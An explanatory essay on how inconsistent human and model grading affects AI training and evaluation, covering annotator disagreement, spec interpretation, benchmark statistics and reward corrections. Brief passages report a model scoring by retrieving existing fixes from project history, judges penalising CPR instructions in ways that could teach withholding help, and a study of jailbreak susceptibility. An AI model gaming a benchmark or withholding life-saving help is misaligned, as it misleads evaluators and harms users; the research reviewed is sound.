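Buyl and colleagues go too far in calling these choices arbitrary, because the annotators were not working from these 21 principles. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic largely let them use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. A consensus can also mean that one principle slightly favours a reply and the other twenty favour neither. It also depends on GPT-4o's judgments of which reply each principle favours. GPT-4o's own choices went against the consensus in less than 1% of the HH-RLHF pairs, compared with 9.3% for Claude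 3.5 Sonnet and 15.6% for DeepSeek-V3. Some of the 28.9% is therefore probably disagreement with GPT-4o, and some is ordinary human error. The figure measures how poorly this list accounts for the labels, but it doesn't measure how many of the labels are unreasonable.

The study also examined what models learn from the choices annotators make when principles conflict. For each annotator or model, Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by how often they won such conflicts. On HH-RLHF, people gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and the lowest to being helpful or obedient and protecting free speech. No principle won every time. The researchers then counted how many pairs of principles a model ranked in the opposite order from people:

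| Model tested on HH-RLHF | Llama-3 8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the human choices | 14.3% | 20.5% |
| Chat model before reinforcement learning | 69.0% | 39.1% |
| Chat model after reinforcement learning | 71.2% | 43.9% |

The reward models picked up most of the human priorities, but the chat models trained with them did not. Buyl and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning may fail to pass on human priorities. However, the chat models' figures hardly changed during training, possibly because they were tested on choosing between two existing replies, whereas reinforcement learning changes which replies they write.

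A label of only "better" or "worse" also omits how the annotator resolved a conflict between principles. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, compares annotators to judges in court, who have to publish their reasons, and proposes that annotators or AI systems record why one principle prevailed over another. Without that record, a reader can't tell whether the annotator preferred "See a doctor" because they valued expertise or because the other reply was rude.

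### One specification, several readings

A longer document, such as OpenAI's detailed Model Spec for how its models should behave, also leaves room for interpretation. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, used AI models to write more than 410,000 requests that set one value against another, and collected replies from twelve leading models. One request asked for an unqualified guarantee that moving a company's computing to the cloud would halve its costs, which set obeying the user against giving sound business advice.

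Three judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the whole specification and checked 5,000 replies from OpenAI models against it. Claude flagged 48.1% of the replies as violations or possible violations, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of replies, Claude and Gemini on 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8%. Two judges flagging replies at random at Claude's and o3's rates would agree on about 51%. Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two graders, was 0.42.

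The judges differed in how they applied the specification, not just in how strict they were. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 passed the reply because nothing in it was false, but Claude failed it because leaving out two well-established theories conflicts with the specification's requirement of factual accuracy. In another case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Claude objected to the refusal because the specification allows users to transform their own text. Gemini accepted it because the specification also allows a model to push back politely when a request seems to go against the user's interests.

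Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to such differences in interpretation. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) examines how much of such disagreement is due to chance, using a different set of principles. Two models disagreed about which reply a principle favoured in 27.8% of cases, while one model disagreed with itself across repeated runs in 19.5%. The gap of about 8 points is evidence that the models interpret the principles differently, but random variation alone could produce more than two-thirds as much disagreement as there was between models.

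Some rules are much more ambiguous than others. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had five model judges apply 56 rules. For 20 of the rules, the judges failed to reach a unanimous verdict in more than half of the scenarios. Unanimity among five judges is a demanding test, though. If each judge independently departed from the usual verdict 13% of the time, they would be unanimous only half the time. Giving the judges guidance on how to interpret the rules reduced the disagreement.

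Detailed definitions can still leave hard cases. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes 191 disagreements that remained when Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled real conversations using a detailed written standard. In most of a random sample of these disagreements, each model had cited a different provision that was actually in the standard. For example, one provision covers the presence of a slur and another exempts educational discussion. A human adjudicator could settle such cases only by relying on a view from outside the standard about how suspicious to be of the user.

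Graders can agree on how to apply a rule even when its wording doesn't express what the developer wanted. The Model Spec says that in an emergency, a model should admit its lack of expertise and give only generic advice. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *SpecEval* that model judges therefore marked replies that explained how to perform CPR as violations, even though those instructions could save the person's life. A model trained with those verdicts as rewards could learn to withhold the instructions.

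Ambiguity in the specification may also affect the models trained on it. Zhang and colleagues compared five models that OpenAI trains to follow its specification: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. They sampled 1,000 requests at random and another 1,000 on which the models differed widely in how much they favoured each of the competing values. They used a majority vote of the three judges to decide whether each reply complied with the specification.

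| Requests | All five models complied | All five models failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI models diverged strongly | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The first column would differ somewhat even if the specification were perfectly clear, because five varied replies are more likely to include a bad one. The second column is more informative because varied replies should make it more likely that at least one complies, yet all five failed nearly five times as often. Zhang and colleagues read many of these requests and found incompatible requirements in the specification. For instance, models are supposed to assume that users have good intentions but also to avoid providing dangerous information, and they may be unable to do both when a user asks for risky technical details.

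These results support a link between ambiguity and divergence, but they don't show that ambiguity caused it. The five models differ in size, age and training, and nobody trained a matching set of models on a clearer specification. Zhang and colleagues also designed the requests to be difficult, so the percentages don't describe everyday use.

### Does contradictory feedback make a model unpredictable?

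Experiments that deliberately train models on contradictory answers show that inconsistent feedback can still produce orderly behaviour. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one condition, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In the other, they followed a single false rule for each type of problem, as if they came from another grader who consistently applied a different standard.

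Krestnikov then measured how the models divided their probability between the correct solution and all the wrong ones the error generator could have produced. A model that copied the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50%. The largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, gave it 59.0% when trained with random errors and 48.8% when trained with the false rule. About half of that 1.2-point shortfall from 50% disappeared when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. The model had learned to discount random errors slightly, but not errors that followed a consistent rule. On 500 new problems, models trained with random errors answered 52.8% correctly, compared with 35.5% for those trained with the false rule.

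Both results were stable across four random seeds, which set the chance elements of a training run. The standard deviation of accuracy on new problems was 1.0 points with random errors and 1.8 points with the false rule. The balance of the data had a much larger effect. The model rated the false solution as more likely in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did.

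These results are limited evidence about graders because the models learned by imitating text, not from rewards, and were tiny by current standards, although the contrast between random and consistent errors also held at up to 3.08 billion parameters. The false rules also did not all do equally well. In a separate experiment, the correct solution kept a small advantage over a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem.

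*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) comes closer to feedback training, with experiments on three language models and five post-training methods. The training data mixed the values of the two main US political parties in eleven proportions. When the mix was uneven, the models leaned further towards the larger side than the data did, with all three random seeds. The score for agreement with Democratic positions typically varied by 0.012 to 0.076 between seeds, depending on the model and method. That is enough to change individual answers, but the lean was predictable. The measurements of variation cover only questions within the scope of the training data.

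Models can also differ from run to run even when nobody has introduced a contradiction. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 one-billion-parameter models, trained on 25 mixtures of text with three random seeds per mixture. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order, and recorded how often each of the 150 resulting models complied with each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

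Two models that differed only in the order of the safety examples gave nearly the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for pairs whose initial training on text used different seeds, even though the text and the safety data were the same. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was most effective against both models in only 27% of these pairs. When two models refuse different requests, the difference could therefore have arisen before safety training began, rather than from contradictory safety labels.

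Reward models also vary. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten trained in the same way on the same human preferences. Their scores for the same response had an average variance above 4, or a standard deviation of roughly 2. The gap between the preferred and rejected response also varied substantially, so the models' scores differed by more than a constant offset. The preference data probably contained some human disagreement, which may have contributed to the variation, but measuring how much would require training ten more reward models on consistent labels.

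The experiments show that a model trained on two standards learns a mixture of them, which depends on each standard's share of the data and tends to exaggerate the majority. They do not show that contradictory labels make a model's behaviour vary more between training runs or on new kinds of request. Testing this would require comparing the variation on new requests after training with contradictory labels and after training with consistent ones, which neither Krestnikov's experiment nor the one on party values did.

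Suppose one grader marks mostly medical questions and is cautious, while another marks mostly legal questions and is frank. A model trained on their labels could plausibly learn caution for medicine and frankness for law. A question about medical negligence involves both subjects, and the labels don't determine which standard the model will apply. The developer would then find it hard to predict the model's behaviour on such questions, even if every training run gave the same result.

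### Keeping the disagreement

Many researchers think developers should not try to remove disagreement. If six doctors pass a reply and four fail it, recording only the majority verdict discards the fact that four doctors saw a problem. Researchers who study "human label variation" treat such splits as part of the data, and those in the related field of pluralistic alignment look for ways to make AI systems reflect a range of human values. Razeghi cites work by Kirk and colleagues showing that judgements of AI replies vary between people and cultures, so a dataset's labels depend on who supplied them.

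There is evidence that models can learn from disagreement among graders. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) compares two ways of training classifiers on three datasets of images and text. One uses the majority label, and the other uses the full distribution of annotators' answers, so a reply that 60% of doctors passed would count as 60% pass and 40% fail. The second method was at least as accurate as the first, and its models were least certain on roughly the same items that divided the annotators. Its predictions were also closer to the annotators' distribution, by 32% on average on a standard measure of the distance between distributions, but this matters less because the models were trained to match that distribution.

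Training a reward model on every annotator's label may not be enough to make its scores reflect disagreement. In theory, two responses that split annotators evenly should get nearly equal scores. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models gave disputed pairs score gaps similar to those for pairs on which annotators agreed, even when trained on all the labels. Such a model would reward a policy about as strongly for taking a side on a divisive question as for getting an easy one right. The Borda theorem describes an ideal reward model with unlimited data, but a real one has to predict how people would judge pairs that were not in its training data.

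The main objection to preserving disagreement among graders is that somebody still has to decide what to do with it. A classifier can report that 60% of doctors would pass a reply, but a chatbot has to send the patient something. It could send what most doctors prefer, what the most cautious doctor would accept, or an explanation of both positions. Each option applies somebody's standard, even the explanation of both positions, which most of the doctors might find too long.

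*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences contains an implicit rule for combining them. Developers therefore use such a rule even if they don't choose one. With the usual reward model, the rule is roughly a Borda count, and its result depends on who happened to label the data and which responses they saw. A developer may have good reasons to accept this rule, but the college-admissions example shows that it can leave out a minority with a great deal at stake.

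A developer can state whose standard applies and still keep a record of the disagreement. For example, it could store every doctor's verdict and reason, train on the specialists' view, and let others check how the result would change if patients decided instead. Buyl and colleagues note that OpenAI selected labellers partly by how well they agreed with its own researchers, so critics know what the standard is even if they dislike it. Anthropic told crowdworkers to follow their own intuitions. This brought in more points of view, but Buyl and colleagues had to work out afterwards what those intuitions had been, using 21 principles and another company's model.

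## What counts as a reproducible evaluation?

Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 70% of a benchmark's 500 questions correctly, and another laboratory tries to reproduce the result. The laboratory could aim for exactly the same outputs, the same score within a stated margin of error, or the same conclusion using its own questions and software.

| What should match | What it takes | A claim that needs it |
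|---|---|---|
| Every output, bit for bit | same weights, software, hardware and random seeds, and arithmetic that other users' requests can't affect | "The model really does give this reply" |
| The score, within a stated error | same questions, prompts, tools and grader, and an estimate of the error | "This model scores 70% on this benchmark" |
| The conclusion | new questions and an independently built setup | "This model is better at maths than that one" |

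Reproducing identical outputs is the hardest to achieve but adds the least evidence, because an exact rerun repeats any grading mistake. It is mainly useful for finding bugs, because when an engineer changes one line of code, any difference in the output must come from that line. A saved copy of the outputs is usually enough to check a grader, since anyone can grade them again without running the model.

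### Two vocabularies

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed. Its *Artifact Review and Badging* defines a result as repeatable if researchers can reliably repeat their own computation. A result is reproducible if an independent group can obtain it with the original authors' code and data, and replicable if an independent group can obtain it with its own materials.

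The JCGM's metrology term, *measurement reproducibility*, is broader than the ACM's *reproducibility* because it also covers a change of measuring system. If a second laboratory builds its own harness and uses its own judge model, a metrologist would call agreement between the two laboratories reproducibility, while the ACM would call it replicability. Metrologists also treat reproducibility as a matter of degree, such as a standard deviation of 1.5 points between laboratories, whereas a paper either has the ACM's badge or doesn't.

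ACM's usage was once closer to metrology's. In version 1.0 of its badging rules, ACM said it had taken "repeatability" and "reproducibility" directly from the metrologists' vocabulary. ACM then swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match the usage of other sciences (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). A computing paper from 2019 may therefore use "replicated" where one from 2021 uses "reproduced".

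### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same output

At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. Often it doesn't, because the probabilities themselves change slightly from run to run. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. A computer that keeps three significant digits could add 1,000, 4 and 4 in two ways:

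(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000 + 4 = 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,000 + 8 = 1,010

In the first line, rounding removes each 4 as soon as the computer adds it. In the second, the computer adds the two 4s first to get 8, and 1,008 rounds up to 1,010.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab (September 2025), disputes many engineers' view that the order changes mainly because parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable sequence. Repeating the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one graphics processor gave identical results.

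The main cause of the variation is the batch size, which is the number of requests the server handles together. When the batch is large, each processor core can do whole sums. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and combine the parts, which changes the order of the additions. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them.

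The rounding differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. But once one token changes, everything after it can change too. Thinking Machines Lab gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". A model judge's verdict can change in the same way when two verdicts are almost equally probable.

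The company then rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. The new software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 short replies in a test with a smaller model, although the engineers had not put much effort into optimising it. Replies are also guaranteed to be identical only on one combination of hardware and software, since a different processor may add in a different order. An outside evaluator who uses a company's online service generally can't control the hardware or the software.

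### Matching arithmetic in training

The same rounding differences can affect reinforcement learning, where one program usually writes the responses and another calculates the updates. Even with identical weights, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same response. The update rule assumes that the responses came from exactly the policy it is adjusting, so each update is slightly off. Developers can correct for this by multiplying each update by a weight:

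weight = probability in the training program / probability in the sampling program

If the training program gives a token a probability of 0.22 and the sampling program gave it 0.20, the weight is 1.1.

Thinking Machines Lab trained a Qwen model on maths problems in three ways. Without the correction, the reward collapsed partway through, at about the time the two programs' probabilities diverged sharply. With the correction, training went smoothly, and the gap between their probabilities stayed small apart from occasional spikes. When the engineers made the two programs' arithmetic identical, the gap was exactly zero and training was smooth without any correction.

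This was a single experiment with one run of each kind, but it shows that a collapse can have a cause unrelated to the grader. It doesn't show that training needs identical arithmetic, since the correction also prevented the collapse. The recorded reward fell here, whereas in the collapses Egashira and colleagues reported, only true accuracy did. A developer who sees training fail should therefore check for a numerical mismatch as well as a faulty grader.

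### The error in a benchmark score

A score can be perfectly repeatable and still be a poor estimate of how the model would do on other questions of the same kind. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02

If a model answers 70% of 500 questions correctly, the standard error is about 2 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 74%. Halving the width of that interval takes four times as many questions. Small benchmarks give wide intervals. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval of 74% to 89%.

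The calculation treats the questions as a random sample from a larger set. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released in February 2026, calls performance on that larger set "generalized accuracy" and performance on the actual questions "benchmark accuracy". Running the benchmark several times improves the estimate of benchmark accuracy much more than the estimate of generalized accuracy. In the table, half of the variance in the 500 results comes from differences in question difficulty, and half from variation in the model's answers to the same question.

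| Runs per question | Standard error, these 500 questions | Standard error, similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.4 |

Even with unlimited runs, the score has an error of 1.4 points as an estimate of performance on similar questions, because the benchmark may happen to contain easy or hard ones. Only adding more questions can reduce this error.

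Coding agents' scores vary widely between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. The single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was chosen, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. Most papers report only one run, so an improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

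NIST suggests a statistical model that estimates an ability for each AI system and a difficulty for each question. In a test on 22 language models, it often gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, though it relies on more assumptions. It can also separate how much results vary on the same question from how much they vary between questions. The language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables of data and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic questions, results on the table problems varied less on the same question but more from one question to another.

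Questions that share material need a further correction. If five questions are about the same passage, a model that misunderstands the passage may get all five wrong, so they provide less information than five unrelated questions. For groups of m questions whose results have a correlation of ρ within each group, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the 500 questions come from 100 passages, with five questions each and a correlation of 0.5 within each passage. The interval widens by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, from 4 points either side to about 7. The benchmark is then only as informative as 167 unrelated questions.

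### Comparing two models on the same questions

ISED warns that if one model scores 83 out of 100 and another 87, their overlapping confidence intervals may leave no statistical reason to think the second is better. But overlapping intervals don't settle the matter when both models answered the same questions. Take models A and B, which score 70% and 73% on the 500 questions:

| | B right | B wrong |
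|---|---|---|
| A right | 335 | 15 |
| A wrong | 30 | 120 |

If the evaluator knows only the two scores and treats them as independent, the difference is 3 points with a margin of 5.6 either way, so A could well be the better model. The full table gives a more precise answer. The models gave equally good answers to 455 questions, so only the other 45 distinguish them:

standard error of the difference = √(30 + 15 − (30 − 15)² / 500) / 500 ≈ 0.013

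The margin of error shrinks to about 2.6 points, which leaves B ahead by between 0.4 and 5.6 points. Pairing the results removes most of the variation in difficulty, because a question that is hard for A is usually hard for B too. It would have helped very little if the models had disagreed on 200 questions instead of 45. Other researchers can make such comparisons only if the evaluator publishes the result for each question.

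### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Anthropic describes two measures of this. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the second, pass^k, is the chance that all of them do. For a task on which an agent succeeds 75% of the time:

pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

pass^3 = 0.75³ ≈ 42%

A programmer who can test several drafts and keep one that works may care most about pass@k, but an airline whose agent changes customers' bookings needs a high pass^k.

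An evaluator can't calculate either measure from an average across tasks. Suppose another agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds half the time on the rest. It also averages 75%, but its pass^3 is (1 + 0.125) / 2, or about 56%. The evaluator has to repeat each task to estimate pass^k.

Raising the observed success rate on a task to the power k tends to overstate pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts, cubing 0.6 gives 22%. A better estimate is the share of possible sets of three attempts that contain only successes, which is 20 of 120, or 17%.

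Grading errors can inflate pass@k and lower pass^k. If a grader randomly accepts 5% of wrong answers, an agent that can never solve a task still has about a 40% chance of appearing to solve it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰). False negatives do more damage to pass^k. If the grader rejects 5% of right answers, the agent with a 75% success rate has a measured pass^3 of about 36% instead of 42%. Unless the grader's error rate is known, a low pass^k could mean either an unreliable agent or flaky tests.

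### What the harness and the computer change

The harness is the software that gives a model its tasks and tools, runs its attempts and collects the results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) kept the harness, the tasks and the Claude model the same and varied only the limits on computing resources such as memory. It did this for six settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Three of them show the pattern:

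| Resource limit | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | about +2 points, within the noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Extra resources up to three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes, and most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, the agent could also use methods that need a lot of memory, which made the benchmark easier.

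On one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a large collection of data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the computer runs out of memory before they have written any code. Other models do the calculation with the basic tools that come with Python. If the evaluator wants to know only whether a model can do the task, the tight limit causes a systematic error, because models that take the first approach always fail under it. If the standard includes economical use of memory, it is correct to fail them. Anthropic considers both kinds of test worthwhile but objects to reporting a score without stating the memory limit.

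The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, but did not measure this formally. It recommends doubting leads under 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched their settings. That threshold comes largely from one benchmark and one company's models, so it is only a rough guide for other benchmarks and models.

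Internet access can affect scores more than memory does. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, found that in 63% of its successful repairs on SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked access to the projects' version history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, so the gap between the two grew from 12.4 to 19.0 points. Another laboratory that allowed the same open access would probably have got similar high scores, even though those scores measured the wrong skill.

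Developers sometimes leave out tasks that their systems can't run. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure difficulties. A score of 70% on those 477 could mean anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

No choice of harness is neutral either. A simple standard harness is easier for others to run, but Epoch AI says that measuring what frontier models can do requires using leading products such as Claude Code. These products can change between evaluations.

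Evaluations without agents have similar problems. Gupta and Joshi report that how the final answer is extracted from a response can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points. Xin's audit of answer checkers found comparable differences in how they treat equivalent answers. The effects of such choices don't average out over more questions, so a confidence interval doesn't account for them.

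### What official bodies ask for

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires companies that sign it to ensure that their evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Broadly, a result has internal validity if it reflects what the evaluator meant to test rather than a fault in the setup, and external validity if it also holds outside the test. The European Commission says that this part of the code is relevant only to the small number of companies whose models pose systemic risk under the AI Act.

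The code's appendix on evaluations sets no margin of error or minimum number of runs, but it requires that evaluation teams have enough computing power for reruns and enough time, which it suggests should be at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Companies must also bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe, or they have searched early and found nobody suitable.

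In the United States, the guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers how to choose and run a benchmark, and how to analyse and report the results. NIST says that consistent practices for making AI evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge".

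Ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, have since built on the draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The paper recommends that evaluators run each question several times, report the uncertainty, and compare a model judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. It also warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities depending on which company serves it, for instance because one company stores the weights less precisely.

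Under the guidance, evaluators should always grade every model with the same criteria, rubrics and graders. But if the aim is to find out what each model can do, they may adapt the prompt, since a prompt that suits one model may make another look worse than it is. They should adjust prompts on one set of questions and report results on another. Otherwise they may pick the prompt that happened to do best on those questions, and the score will be too high.

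### What a report has to disclose

Most of the items below come from ISED, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and Anthropic. The statistics of paired comparisons and grouped questions account for the rest. For others to repeat an evaluation, a report should state:

- the claim that the evaluation is meant to support, and the kind of use it applies to
- where the questions came from, when and in what language someone wrote them, which ones share material, and which ones the evaluator left out
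- the exact version of the model, the company that served it, its temperature and reasoning effort, and whether its safeguards were on
- the version of the harness, the full prompts, the tools, and any internet access
- the time limit, the memory reserved for each task, and the amount at which the system stops the task
- the grader: a program's code and settings, a judge model's version and prompt, or the instructions to human graders, together with error rates on a sample that someone has checked
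- the number of runs, the formula for the score, and a confidence interval that says whether it covers these questions or similar ones
- the result for each question, with logs of the model's outputs and the judge's verdicts
- the settings that the evaluator tried and discarded
- any relationship between the evaluator and the developer

Different readers need different parts of the list. Someone who wants to regrade the outputs needs the logs and the rubric but not the memory limit, while someone who wants to rerun a coding agent needs nearly every item. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open which items evaluators with little money should prioritize.

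### Keeping the questions secret

Publishing all of a benchmark's questions can ruin it, because they can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well by remembering the answers. Developers can also use published questions to generate similar training examples, so ISED recommends keeping a large proportion of the questions private. Some material is dangerous in itself, such as detailed questions about weapons or working methods for getting around a model's safeguards.

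Private questions can show whether a model has benefited from seeing the public ones. Suppose an evaluator randomly divides 500 questions into two halves and publishes one half. If a later model scores 85% on the public half and 70% on the private half, the 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. With only 50 private questions, the margin would be about 13 points, and a moderate amount of memorisation would be hard to detect.

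But secrecy also makes faulty questions harder to find. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates, after a detailed audit, that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Outsiders can't do such an audit without seeing the tasks. A private benchmark with the same faults could give stable scores for years.

A common compromise is to let an independent body hold the questions and check them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST scheme that tests models on unseen data, starting with models that handle both images and text. ISED suggests giving the public a general description and sharing sensitive details only with developers and trusted bodies such as governments. Testing a model through its developer's servers can still expose the questions, so the EU code forbids companies from storing or analysing outside evaluators'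 test inputs without express permission.

Outsiders can't reproduce the exact score on secret questions, but they can still test the conclusion. If the report describes the kinds of question, their difficulty and the grading standard, another laboratory can write 500 new questions and see whether the same model scores highest. This takes more work than rerunning someone else's code, but it can reveal errors in the original questions that a rerun would repeat.

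## How can an inconsistent signal be made fit for training?

The right remedy depends on why the verdicts vary. Averaging reduces random error but not a mistake that the judge always makes, and a clearer rubric won't fix a test that fails by chance. A developer should therefore find the cause first, by regrading a sample of outputs and comparing the verdicts with trusted ones.

### Narrowing an ambiguous question

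Suppose ten doctors mark a reply about paracetamol out of ten, and their marks run from 4 to 9. The developer can replace the single mark with criteria that each doctor passes or fails:

- It gives the correct maximum daily dose.
- It warns against taking other medicines that contain paracetamol.
- It explains when to see a doctor.
- It doesn't contradict the reference answer.

The developer, not each doctor, then decides how much each criterion counts. If a quality such as clarity still has to be scored on a scale, the developer can add anchors, which describe what each score means and give an example. More detailed scoring rules made Jia and colleagues' judge of plan quality more consistent.

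The fourth criterion needs a reference answer, and reference answers also help whoever writes the rubric. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained with rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on HealthBench, compared with 35.9 when the rubric writer had them. A likely reason is that a rubric writer without a reference has to work out the right answer alone, and any mistake becomes a criterion that rewards wrong answers.

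The evidence that splitting a score improves training is weaker. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) used a judge that passed or failed each criterion separately, and the trained model's accuracy on heart questions rose from 36.2% to 50.2%. But that gain is measured against the original model and includes an earlier stage of training on example answers, so it doesn't show that separate criteria work better than one overall score.

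Some criteria also remain vague after the split. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's verdicts on 600 criteria with human ones. They agreed 90.9% of the time, weighted by the criteria's importance, and most disagreements were about softer qualities such as completeness, specificity and clarity.

Splitting a score into separate criteria also takes more requests to the judge. If a training step produces 256 responses and each rubric has eight criteria, judging every criterion separately means 2,048 requests instead of 256. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, reduced the number of requests with a method from adaptive exams. A small network predicts how hard each criterion is and how well it separates good responses from bad ones, and the judge then grades only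 the most informative criteria. With half of the criteria, the trained policy scored within 0.1 points of one trained on all of them with ordinary weights. Each result comes from a single training run, so the true difference could be larger. The method also assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality. Whether a reply warns about a rare allergy may be a poor indicator of its general quality, so the method could skip that criterion even though it matters to some patients.

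If experts still disagree after the developer has clarified the wording, the developer can drop the item from training. A cutoff, such as keeping only items on which at least eight of ten doctors agree, is a judgement call, and there is little direct evidence about how such cutoffs affect the trained policy. Dropping items also means the policy gets no feedback on contested questions, where users may most need a careful answer. When doctors disagree because they hold different standards, the developer can instead state whose standard applies, or train a reward model to predict the range of opinions.

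### Correcting the update for random error

The simplest way to reduce random error is to grade each response several times and average the grades, but three gradings take three times as much work, and averaging helps little if the grader tends to repeat its mistakes. Another approach is to grade each response once and correct the training update for the grader's known error rates. Cai and colleagues developed two such corrections.

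Their backward correction replaces each recorded reward with

corrected reward = (recorded reward − a) / J

where a is the false positive rate, b is the false negative rate and J is 1 − a − b. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, J is 0.7. An accepted response then earns (1 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one earns (0 − 0.1) / 0.7 = −0.14. These rewards look odd, but their averages are correct:

| | Chance of earning 1.29 | Chance of earning −0.14 | Average reward |
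|---|---|---|---|
| Right response | 80% | 20% | 1 |
| Wrong response | 10% | 90% | 0 |

The correction doesn't identify which verdicts were mistaken, so individual rewards can still be wrong. Rewards also become more extreme as J approaches zero. If a and b are both 0.45, J is 0.1, and an accepted response earns 5.5 while a rejected one earns −4.5. Right responses still earn 1 on average, but single rewards are so far from that average that training needs a great many of them. Small mistakes in estimating the error rates also matter more. If the developer estimates both rates at 0.48 instead of 0.45, the rewards become 13 and −12.

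The forward correction avoids the division and needs only b. It multiplies the gradient for an accepted response by b and the gradient for a rejected response by b − 1, which are 0.2 and −0.8 in this example. The average multipliers are then

right response: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0

wrong response: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.70

On average, training lowers the probability of wrong responses with a strength of J and does not directly change the probability of right ones. Since the probabilities of all responses add up to one, the right ones become more probable.

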